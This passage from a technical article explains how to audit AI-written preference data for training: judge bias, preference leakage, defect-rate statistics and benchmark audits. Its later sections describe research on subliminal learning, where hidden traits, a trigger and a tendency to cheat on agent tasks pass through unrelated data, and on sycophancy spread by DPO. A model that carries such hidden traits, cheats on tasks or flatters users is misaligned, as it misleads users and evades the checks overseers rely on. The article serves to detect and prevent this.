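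### When the auditor resembles the rewriter

The auditor should also differ from the models that wrote and repaired the text. If it makes the same factual error as the rewriter, it will accept the rewriter's false claim. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

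In a related test, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

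*Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil language model whose training data provides a small example. The data consisted of example conversations for fine-tuning, not preference pairs, and a larger model, the teacher, wrote most of the replies. One reply gave the wrong founder and year for Tamil Wikipedia, and the teacher twice marked it correct. When the teacher checked another set of its own items, it accepted all of the first 300.

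The team then had a separate judge model check 600 randomly sampled records. It flagged 12, and the team read those and confirmed that all were real errors. The two checks covered different items, but if 2% of the 300 the teacher checked had also been wrong, the teacher would have missed about six errors. The team read only the records the judge flagged, so the 2% error rate is a minimum that excludes any errors the judge missed.

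A judge can also favour text for its style. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. This is a risk for an audit because the rewriter usually wrote the chosen responses. An auditor that favours the rewriter's style may rate the chosen response as better when it is worse.

The evidence for self-preference is mixed. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) analysed 1,460 human comparisons and found that most of twelve judge models favoured their own responses and those of sibling models. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that leading models were more lenient towards their own families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a simple comparison can also confuse bias with quality, because a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they really are better.

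Preference leakage is a less direct form of the same bias, in which a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral-7B, called a student, on each set of answers. Two judges, each related to one of the generators, compared these students. The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a judge gives its related student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student.

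| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer and series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The scores fall as the generator and judge become less closely related, so an auditor from a different developer should be less biased towards the rewriter's text. But leakage doesn't always occur. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the generators and judges, the score for the Mistral students was −0.1%.

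Style seems to account for much of the bias. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the students' answers to remove stylistic features reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Passing the chosen and rejected responses through the same rewriter, as recommended earlier, may therefore make the audit fairer too.

Leakage was only 5.2% when Li and colleagues trained the students with DPO, but that figure may not apply to rewritten preference data. In that test, the large models only judged which of two sampled responses was better. In a correction pipeline, the rewriter also writes the responses, so more of its style can reach the student.

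### A weaker but unrelated auditor

An auditor unrelated to the QC model is not much use if it is too weak to recognise defects, but a weak, unrelated model can still catch more of the QC model's misses than a stronger, related one. Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench results illustrate this trade-off. The small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with the leading models' errors.

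The next table applies the joint-miss formula to these figures, assuming that the QC model is a leading model with 92% accuracy and that the judges do not see the labels. The last two columns are for a sample of 1,000 accepted pairs, 50 of them inverted.

| Auditor | Inverted pairs caught | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 40% | 20 | 33 |
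| Small open-weight model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 55% | 27 | 314 |

The small model finds seven more inverted pairs but raises almost ten times as many false alarms. That might be acceptable if people can read all 341 pairs it flags. But its flag rate of 34% is a far worse estimate of the defect rate than the leading model's 5.3%, which is close to the true 5% only because that model's missed defects and false alarms happen to nearly cancel out.

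Combining strong and weak judges has mixed results. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the accuracy of their majority vote on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a set of safety pairs where the leading models had only a small advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three-model panel. That test had only 300 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

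Liu and colleagues found that adding a weak judge to a stronger one reduced agreement with human labels. On database queries, GPT-5.4-mini alone agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. Kappa fell to 0.57 when GPT-4o-mini also had to flag a query, and to 0.07 when a flag from either model was enough. When the two models disagreed, GPT-5.4-mini was right 142 times and GPT-4o-mini 12 times.

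Three strong judges, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, reached a kappa of 0.79 when they decided only the queries on which they all agreed. They left the other 10% to people, which explains most of the gain. When a majority vote decided every query, kappa was 0.73, hardly better than the 0.72 that Qwen reached alone. Before adding a judge, Liu and colleagues suggest checking which model is right when the two disagree, because if one is nearly always right, the other mostly adds noise.

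Chen and colleagues also found signs that ability can matter more than independence. In an unplanned comparison on only 21 tasks, they had four models write test inputs for software repairs. Inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model, were best at stopping wrong repairs, and models did no worse when testing their own repairs than when testing each other's. However, the expected results came from running the original program, so a model's mistake about the correct output could not make a wrong output pass, as it could when an auditor judges prose.

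A strong model from a different developer than the rewriter, repair and QC models is therefore a sensible default, but its independence needs testing. A team can collect pairs with human-confirmed defects, run the QC model on them, and give the auditor only the pairs that the QC model accepts. The share of these that the auditor catches is the sensitivity that matters, because the audit is meant to find defects that QC missed. With 500 defective pairs and a QC sensitivity of 80%, about 100 pairs would remain for this test, and an estimated auditor sensitivity of 40% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The test set should contain the same types of defect as the real dataset, because two models may tend to miss the same false claims but not the same inverted labels.

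## Estimating the defects that remain

In the 10,000-pair example, the final dataset had 9,284 pairs, and 536 of them (5.8%) were defective. A real team would not know how many were defective and would have to estimate the number by auditing a sample. The estimate can be wrong because the sample contains unusually many or few defects by chance, or because the auditor misjudges the pairs it reads.

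### What a sample can show

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random from the finished dataset, with each pair equally likely to be chosen. The first 1,000 pairs in the file would not work as a sample, because they may all come from one source or from an early version of the rewriter.

Suppose for now that the auditor makes no mistakes. If it finds *k* defects in *n* pairs, the exact 95% upper bound *u* on the defect rate solves this equation:

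$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,u^{i}(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the probability of finding *k* or fewer defects when the true rate is *u*. At any higher rate, the auditor would find *k* or fewer defects less than 5% of the time. If the auditor finds no defects, the equation reduces to (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Defects found | Upper bound, 100 pairs | Upper bound, 300 pairs | Upper bound, 1,000 pairs |
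|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The example dataset could therefore contain about 270 defective pairs even if a sample of 100 pairs has none. The size of the dataset hardly affects the bound unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. When the defect rate is not close to zero, a two-sided interval is more informative. For instance, 58 defects in 1,000 pairs give a 95% interval of 4.4% to 7.4%.

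A random sample gives little information about rare categories. If 200 of the 9,284 pairs concern medicine, a sample of 1,000 will include about 22 of them, and finding no defects in those 22 would still leave an upper bound of 13% on the medical defect rate. Stratified sampling fixes this by drawing a set number from each category. The team could read 150 medical pairs and 850 others, then weight each group's defect rate by its share of the dataset. If 15 of the medical pairs (10%) and 34 of the others (4%) were defective, the weighted estimate would be 4.1%. Dividing 49 defects by 1,000 pairs would give 4.9%, which is too high because medical pairs make up 15% of the sample but only about 2% of the dataset.

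In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used stratified sampling to audit DelegSearchBench, a test of how well models decide when to search for information. They sampled 100 items that had passed a series of model checks. The sample was spread across languages, subjects and difficulty levels, with at least five items from each of six categories. Five items can reveal a category in which most items are faulty, but a category with no defects in five items could still have a defect rate of 45%.

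### Related items

The binomial formula assumes that errors are independent, which is wrong if items share a source of error. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn competition maths problems into small programs. Each program generates versions of a problem with different numbers and wording, and computes their answers. The team used a program only if it reproduced the known answer to the original problem.

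Six auditors with doctorates in scientific or technical fields solved the new problems without seeing the code. They accepted all 209, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But the 209 problems came from only 149 programs, and a bug in one program could spoil every problem it generates. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%, which is the cautious choice because it assumes that problems from the same program are either all right or all wrong.

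A pipeline may build five preference pairs from one prompt, and a rewriter that misinterprets the prompt may make the same mistake in all five. If a sample contains several pairs from each prompt, the team can calculate the bound on remaining defects from the number of prompts rather than the number of pairs.

The upper bound also rises if the auditor misses defects. If an auditor catches only 70% of defects and flags nothing in 209 unrelated pairs, the bound is 1.4% divided by 0.7, or about 2.0%. The maths auditors probably caught much more than 70%, because they worked out each answer independently. A wrong answer would have passed only if they had made the same mistake as the program.

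### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Most auditors also raise false alarms, and when defects are rare, these can make up a large part of what the auditor flags. Let *r* be the residual defect rate, *s* the auditor's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The share of pairs it flags, *p*, is:

$$p=s\,r+(1-c)(1-r)$$

The first term is the defects that the auditor catches, and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the corresponding equation for a model judge to obtain the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction first published in 1978:

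$$r=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose the audit model has a sensitivity of 0.7 on accepted pairs and a specificity of 0.97. In the example dataset, it flags 4.0% of pairs correctly and 2.8% by mistake, for a total of 6.9% after rounding. The correction recovers the true defect rate of 5.8%, but only if the team has the right error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected defect rate |
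|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 5.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 8.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 5.0% |

A mistake of two percentage points in the specificity changes the result by almost three points, while a mistake of ten points in the sensitivity changes it by only about one. Specificity has the larger effect because it applies to the sound pairs, which make up 94% of the dataset.

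The correction also works badly with a weak auditor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is small. The denominator is 0.67 here, so any error in the flagged share becomes about 1.5 times as large in the corrected rate. The small open-weight auditor in the previous section caught 55% of the inverted pairs and wrongly flagged a third of the sound ones. Its denominator would be about 0.22, which would make errors more than four times as large. The corrected rate is negative when the auditor flags a smaller share of pairs than its assumed false-alarm rate.

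### The human-labelled set

The error rates have to come from pairs that people have judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from such a set and reporting a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in them. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{r^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-r)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

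Here *n* is the number of pairs the audit model reads, *m*₁ is the number of defective pairs in the human-labelled set, and *m*₀ is the number of sound ones. Because *r* is small, the middle term is tiny. If the audit model reads 1,000 pairs and the human-labelled set has 100 defective and 100 sound pairs, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. Adding 200 defective pairs to the labelled set barely changes it, while adding 200 sound pairs lowers it to 1.9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also proposes a way to divide the labels between the two groups that shortens the interval.

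The set should come from accepted pairs, because an auditor usually catches fewer of the defects that the QC model missed. A random sample of 400 accepted pairs would contain about 23 defective pairs and 377 sound ones. However, people's labels on a random sample already give a fairly good estimate of the defect rate on their own. The table compares three ways of using the 400 labels if the audit model reads the other 8,884 pairs.

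| Method | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.2 points |
| Human labels adjusted with the model's verdicts (PPI++) | 0.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the auditor's error rates and ignores how many defects people found. PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers as an alternative, starts from the human result and adjusts it:

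$$\hat r=h+\lambda\,(p-p_h)$$

*h* is the defect rate people found in the labelled sample, *p_h* is the share of that sample that the audit model flags, and *p* is the share it flags among the remaining pairs. The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance. Suppose people find defects in 5.0% of the sample, and the audit model flags 6.0% of the sample but 6.9% of the other pairs. The sample was probably a little cleaner than the dataset, so with λ at about 0.55, the estimate rises to 5.5%. This improves precision about as much as 230 more human labels would.

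Rogan–Gladen is more useful than PPI++ when a team can't label a new sample for every dataset, because PPI++ needs labels from the material under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that Rogan–Gladen can reuse the judge's error rates if they stay the same on the new material. A new rewriter or QC model can change which defects reach the auditor, so the old sensitivity may no longer apply. The old specificity also no longer applies if the new rewriter's style triggers more false alarms, and the example shows how much a small change in specificity matters.

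People also make mistakes, and Yao and colleagues took several steps to reduce them. Three graduate students first practised on 20 items outside the audit and discussed their disagreements, which led to a written guide. They then judged the 100 audit items independently, and the majority decided each verdict. The students could not see the pipeline's explanations for its choices, because those might have persuaded them that an item was sound.

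### When the findings change the data

Yao and colleagues found six defective items out of 100 and removed them from the benchmark. They note that the 6% rate therefore describes the items before removal, and that estimating the rate in the released benchmark would require a new sample.

A team that only deletes the defective items it found can use the audit's defect rate to estimate roughly how many remain, without a second audit. Of the pool's 429 items, 100 were audited and the 6 defective ones were deleted. At the same 6% rate, about 20 of the 329 unaudited items would be defective, which is 4.7% of the 423 items left.

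An audit that covers most of a dataset can remove more of its defects than a smaller audit can. *PhysAlign* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,400 of the 3,341 questions in a benchmark on reading physics diagrams, covering every question from the three smallest sources and a random sample from the three largest. The audit flagged 68 questions (2.8%), of which 66 were corrected and two were excluded from the next release. If the 941 unaudited questions have a defect rate similar to that of the audited questions before repair, about 27 defects remain, or 0.8% of the benchmark, assuming the corrections introduced no new faults.

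A team needs a new sample once it uses the findings to change the rewriter's instructions or the filter, because those changes affect pairs that nobody has read. Picking the version with the lowest measured defect rate also makes the defect rate look too low. Suppose a team makes ten versions of a dataset, each with a true defect rate of 5%, and audits 200 pairs from each. The lowest measured rate will average 2.8%, although that version is no better than the others. A new sample from it would average 5%. The team can therefore use as many samples as it likes during development, but it should draw the one for the published figure after the last change.

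### Why published rates differ so much

Defects can remain after a strict model check. For the *KLEAR* benchmark, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to turn Korean exam questions into harder ones that require the same knowledge. GPT-5.5 also checked the new questions against eleven criteria. People then reviewed 301 questions that had met all eleven and found defects in 49, or 16.3% (95% interval 12.5% to 20.9%).

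Two features of the pipeline may have raised this rate. The same model wrote and checked the questions, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. To keep the questions hard, the team also dropped any that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, answered correctly. A confusing question, or one with a wrong answer key, is more likely to pass that filter. The annotators' most frequent complaint was poor readability, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

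GPT-5.5 then revised the 49 defective questions using the annotators' comments, and 35 passed a second human review. The revision had introduced a new fault in eight of the 14 that failed. Without the second review, these new faults would have entered the benchmark.

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower defect rate for a benchmark on misleading context. Each item includes a true statement that answers the question, a true statement about a different time, place or person, and a false statement made by swapping one answer for another. Two people reviewed each of 150 released items, and both approved 149. The other item used the name Jamie Elliott in the question and James Harry Elliott in the supporting text, without making clear that they were the same person.

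The table compares audits in which people gave the final verdict.

| Items audited | Checks before the audit | Defective | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRA, new versions of problems | Program reproduced the original answer | 0 of 209 | 0% |
| MisleadQA | Two models, then a person for flagged items | 1 of 150 | 0.7% |
| PhysAlign | Model screening and human review | 68 of 2,400 | 2.8% |
| DelegSearchBench | Several models | 6 of 100 | 6.0% |
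| KLEAR | The model that wrote the items | 49 of 301 | 16.3% |
| VeRA, harder problems | Program ran, and a model judged its answer | 566 of 2,299 | 24.6% |

The lowest and highest rates come from the same project. When Cheng and colleagues made a problem harder, they no longer had a known answer to check the program against, so they relied on a model that had to tell the program's answer from slightly altered ones. The human auditors still found ambiguous questions, values that made a problem trivial, and programs that mishandled boundary cases. A preference pair usually has no known answer either, so the rate for the harder problems is probably the more relevant one.

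Earlier human review explains part of MisleadQA's low rate, because it removed many of the defects before the audit. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 checked all 1,100 candidate items, and at least one of them flagged 266. A person then read every flagged item, kept 155 because the reported problems could not be confirmed, excluded 64, and set the other 47 aside for revision or further checking. A raw flag rate can therefore greatly overstate the defect rate, since the models flagged 24% of the candidates and the reviewer dismissed more than half of those flags.

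The audit was also narrower than the screening. The reviewers assumed that the source facts were correct and did not fully assess the wrong answer options, so an item with a false source fact could pass. The sample included only 30 of the 400 minimum-wage items, which came from fixed templates. Finding no defects in a sample of 30 leaves an upper bound of 9.5% on the defect rate for that group. However, the team did not change the benchmark after the audit, so the audit's result applies to the released version, which still contains the one defective item.

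The rule for combining annotators' verdicts can affect the measured defect rate as much as the data does. A KLEAR question counted as defective if any annotator gave it less than a full pass on any criterion, while a DelegSearchBench item counted as defective only if at least two of its three annotators voted against it. All three annotators approved 84 of the 100 DelegSearchBench items, so a rule like KLEAR's would have raised the benchmark's defect rate from 6% to 16%, almost the same as KLEAR's.

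Adding up rates for different types of defect can also overstate how many items are defective. In DelegSearchBench, people found 3 items with unsupported answers, 4 with clues that gave the answer away, 5 with wrongly labelled documents and 4 with poor distractors. These 16 defects occurred in only 6 items. The same overlap may exist in PersonaKnob, the preference dataset described earlier.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the audit model's rates and the student's on PersonaKnob to the model being over-sensitive. The Rogan–Gladen equation shows that slight over-sensitivity would be enough to explain it. The next table gives the false-alarm rate that would produce the gap if the student was always right and the model caught every defect. It also gives what the student's sensitivity would be if the model was always right.

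| Type of defect | Model | Student | Model's false-alarm rate, if the student was right | Student's sensitivity, if the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic scenario | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 43% |
| Good response distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 47% |
| Weak contrast | 8.8% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 56% |

The researchers' explanation is plausible, since a false-alarm rate of 3% to 4% is easy to believe. Each auditor scored three yes-or-no criteria for every type of defect, and an item failed if it failed any one of them, so a false-alarm rate of just over 1% on each criterion would be enough to produce the gap. But it is also possible that a single student misses about half of the subtle defects.

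### Tracing how a label arose

An audit can show that a label is wrong without showing why. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labelling method that stores each step between the responses and the label:

1. A model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, records the topic of the prompt and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the prompt and the response, such as whether the user wants instructions and whether the response is a refusal.
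2. Eight written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts on each response. From best to worst, they are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.
3. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to a response, the pair gets no label.

Anyone with the stored answers, the rules and the ranking can recompute the label without running the model again. Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver, a program for checking logical statements, to confirm that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same response.

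Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a computer. One response refuses, and the other gives the command. The model wrongly records the topic as violence and correctly records that the user wants a method. The rules then classify the refusal as justified and the answer as harmful compliance, so the refusal becomes the chosen response.

Recomputing the label gives the same wrong result, because the rules worked as written. But a person reading the record can see that the topic is wrong. Changing it to "benign" makes the refusal unjustified and the answer helpful, which reverses the label. With the record, people can check a specific question instead of disagreeing vaguely about which response is better.

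Some errors are in the rules. One of the nine questions covers whether a response contains useful information, but none covers whether that information is dangerous. If a user requests instructions on a sensitive topic and the response offers a safe alternative, the rules can classify it as harmful compliance even when every stored answer is correct. People can find this kind of error only by judging the responses without relying on the record.

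Missing labels need checking too. In a test on 200 prompts, the model gave output in the wrong format for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Such prompts never receive a label, so a sample of the finished labels would not reveal the gap.

The method also creates families of related errors. It records each prompt's attributes once and uses them for every response to that prompt. The rules therefore apply the same reading of the prompt to all its responses, but one misreading can produce several wrong labels. An audit should count prompts rather than individual labels when calculating an upper bound, as Cheng and colleagues counted families of maths problems.

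## Defects that reading each pair cannot reveal

Reading pairs one at a time can reveal a reversed label or an invented fact. But a dataset can teach bad behaviour even when every pair passes this audit, because training adds up the differences between chosen and rejected responses across the whole dataset. The closing offer of help in the cooking example was harmless in any single pair and became a problem only because it was repeated. Some traits are harder to spot because they come from the models that wrote or judged the responses and leave no recognisable sign in the text.

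Suppose chosen responses have slightly more of some trait than rejected ones, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. If the differences follow a bell curve, the chosen response has more of the trait in 52% of pairs, which a reader could not tell from chance. The average difference is only 1.6 times its standard error in a sample of 1,000 pairs, but about 16 times in 100,000 pairs. Training on the larger set has a consistent signal to learn from, even though no auditor could point to a faulty pair.

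### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model (the student) picks up a trait from the output of another (the teacher), although the output has nothing to do with the trait. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They told the teacher that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers.
2. They filtered the output to remove any reference to the trait.
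3. They trained the student, a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, to imitate the remaining sequences, and then asked for its favourite animal.

The students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

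Gisler, He and Qiu's own experiment is closer to a rewriting stage. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. One model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. A second model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. One student was trained on the filtered paraphrases and a control student on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the animal prompt, so any gap between the two comes from that prompt.

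Students of the dolphin-loving teacher preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control student did. The gap was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls. The dolphin gap was still 18.1 points when students trained on paraphrases of insults to dolphins. Control students trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults did not clearly change their preference, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result.

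A QC model that compared each rewrite with its source would correctly accept nearly all of these paraphrases, since they are faithful. But no humans checked them, so slight differences in meaning could explain part of the effect.

### When the effect appears

Subliminal learning works most reliably when the student and teacher start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, which also changes what it writes about cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the prompt, the trait barely transferred. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers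 does not shift its activity in the matching direction.

Only a small part of the text may carry the signal that passes on a teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that excluding "divergence tokens" from training mostly removes the transfer. These are the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the original weights. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With one size of add-on, a student answered "wolf"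 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely in full training runs, but they may not apply to the original GPT experiments, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits other than animal preferences can transfer, including a hidden trigger, better letter counting and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, though the results depended heavily on the setup. A test for one suspected trait can miss the problem, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had.

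Using a different base model does not give complete protection either. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which teacher models answered ordinary questions concisely, and filters removed every explicit mention of the bias. The resulting data still transferred the bias between model families such as Gemma and GPT. Unlike number sequences, ordinary prose can contain subtle associations that other models can also learn.

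A model can pass on a trait through its labels alone, without writing any of the responses. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge instructed to love a particular animal then ranked the sequences by how much that instruction raised their probability, and the top and bottom sequences became the chosen and rejected responses. DPO on these pairs shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and swapping the labels shifted it away. This differs from preference leakage, discussed earlier, in which a judge is biased towards related students.

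The effect varied across three animals, and the judge and student were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The main experiment also ranked responses by probability, while most QC models write a verdict. The result is still a reason to avoid using the model being trained as its own QC model.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In these experiments, researchers planted the traits deliberately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a real dataset. Dolci, the open preference dataset used to train OLMo 3, has about 260,000 pairs. In roughly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. GPT-4.1 picked most of the other pairs from the responses of 23 models.

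The sycophancy test used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then challenged each answer, for example with "Are you sure?" When challenged, OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% afterwards.

The explanation follows from how DPO fits the labels. Let *p_C*(*y*) be the probability that the model behind the chosen responses writes response *y*, and *p_R*(*y*) the same probability for the model behind the rejected ones. Given two responses, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that *y*₁ is the chosen one:

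$$P(y_1\text{ chosen})=\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}=\sigma\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr),\qquad r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula behind DPO, with *r*(*y*) as the score. The score that best predicts the labels is therefore high for anything the chosen model is more likely to write than the rejected model is, whether or not it is good. Blank and colleagues approximate this score for sycophancy as the log of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates. They trained students on 15 pairs of models, and the log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The table shows seven of these pairs.

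| Chosen model / rejected model | Their sycophancy rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-0.6B | 5.3% / 0.6% | +2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-14B | 13.6% / 5.3% | +0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9% / 24.2% | +0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B / OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | +0.5 | 17.9% |
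| OLMo-2-32B / OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B / Qwen3-32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B is more than three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B, but training on its chosen responses produced a less sycophantic student because the model that wrote the rejected responses was sycophantic too. Larger models are usually both more capable and more sycophantic, but in the OLMo 2 rows the smaller model is more sycophantic. The student's sycophancy rate rose only when that smaller model wrote the chosen responses, which helps to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of ability.

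Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophancy, but it is not a solution. The student learned to write like the weaker model, and its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because it often gave no usable answer.

Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of Dolci consists of multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 score how far each response endorsed the user's position, without telling it which response was chosen. Chosen and rejected responses scored almost the same. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so individual pairs mostly favored the non-sycophantic response.

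The researchers also did not find a set of bad pairs that could be removed to reduce sycophancy. Deleting the 60,000 most suspect pairs did not reduce it. Under OLMo's usual settings, training on the 25,000 pairs that looked most sycophantic produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses raised it less than half as much, to 21.3%.

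Blank and colleagues suggest taking chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, possibly by having a judge pick them from a large pool. The original data for Tülu 3, another open model, came from such a pool, and DPO on those data lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models, DPO raised sycophancy to 27.0%.

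A correction pipeline has the same weakness if one rewriter produces every chosen response and an older model wrote every rejected one. Light edits may weaken the effect because they leave much of the text unchanged, and passing both responses through the same rewriter should weaken it further. Nobody has tested either remedy for this problem. The student models in the study all had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

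### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, tried to forecast such effects before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, predictive data debugging, which uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as refusals or religious texts.

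The researchers ran Dolci's pairs through a model that had not yet been trained with DPO and recorded which features were active in each response. They grouped pairs on similar subjects without regard to which response was chosen. Within each group, they measured whether a feature was more common on the chosen side than it was in the rest of the data. This comparison removes dataset-wide differences, such as longer chosen responses. They kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the data. A language model then described each group.

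They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci to check the forecasts. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% when they were about particular kinds of prompt. Both figures come from comparing one set of internal measurements with another, on prompts from Dolci itself, so they don't show how often a written warning such as "the model will flatter users" comes true.

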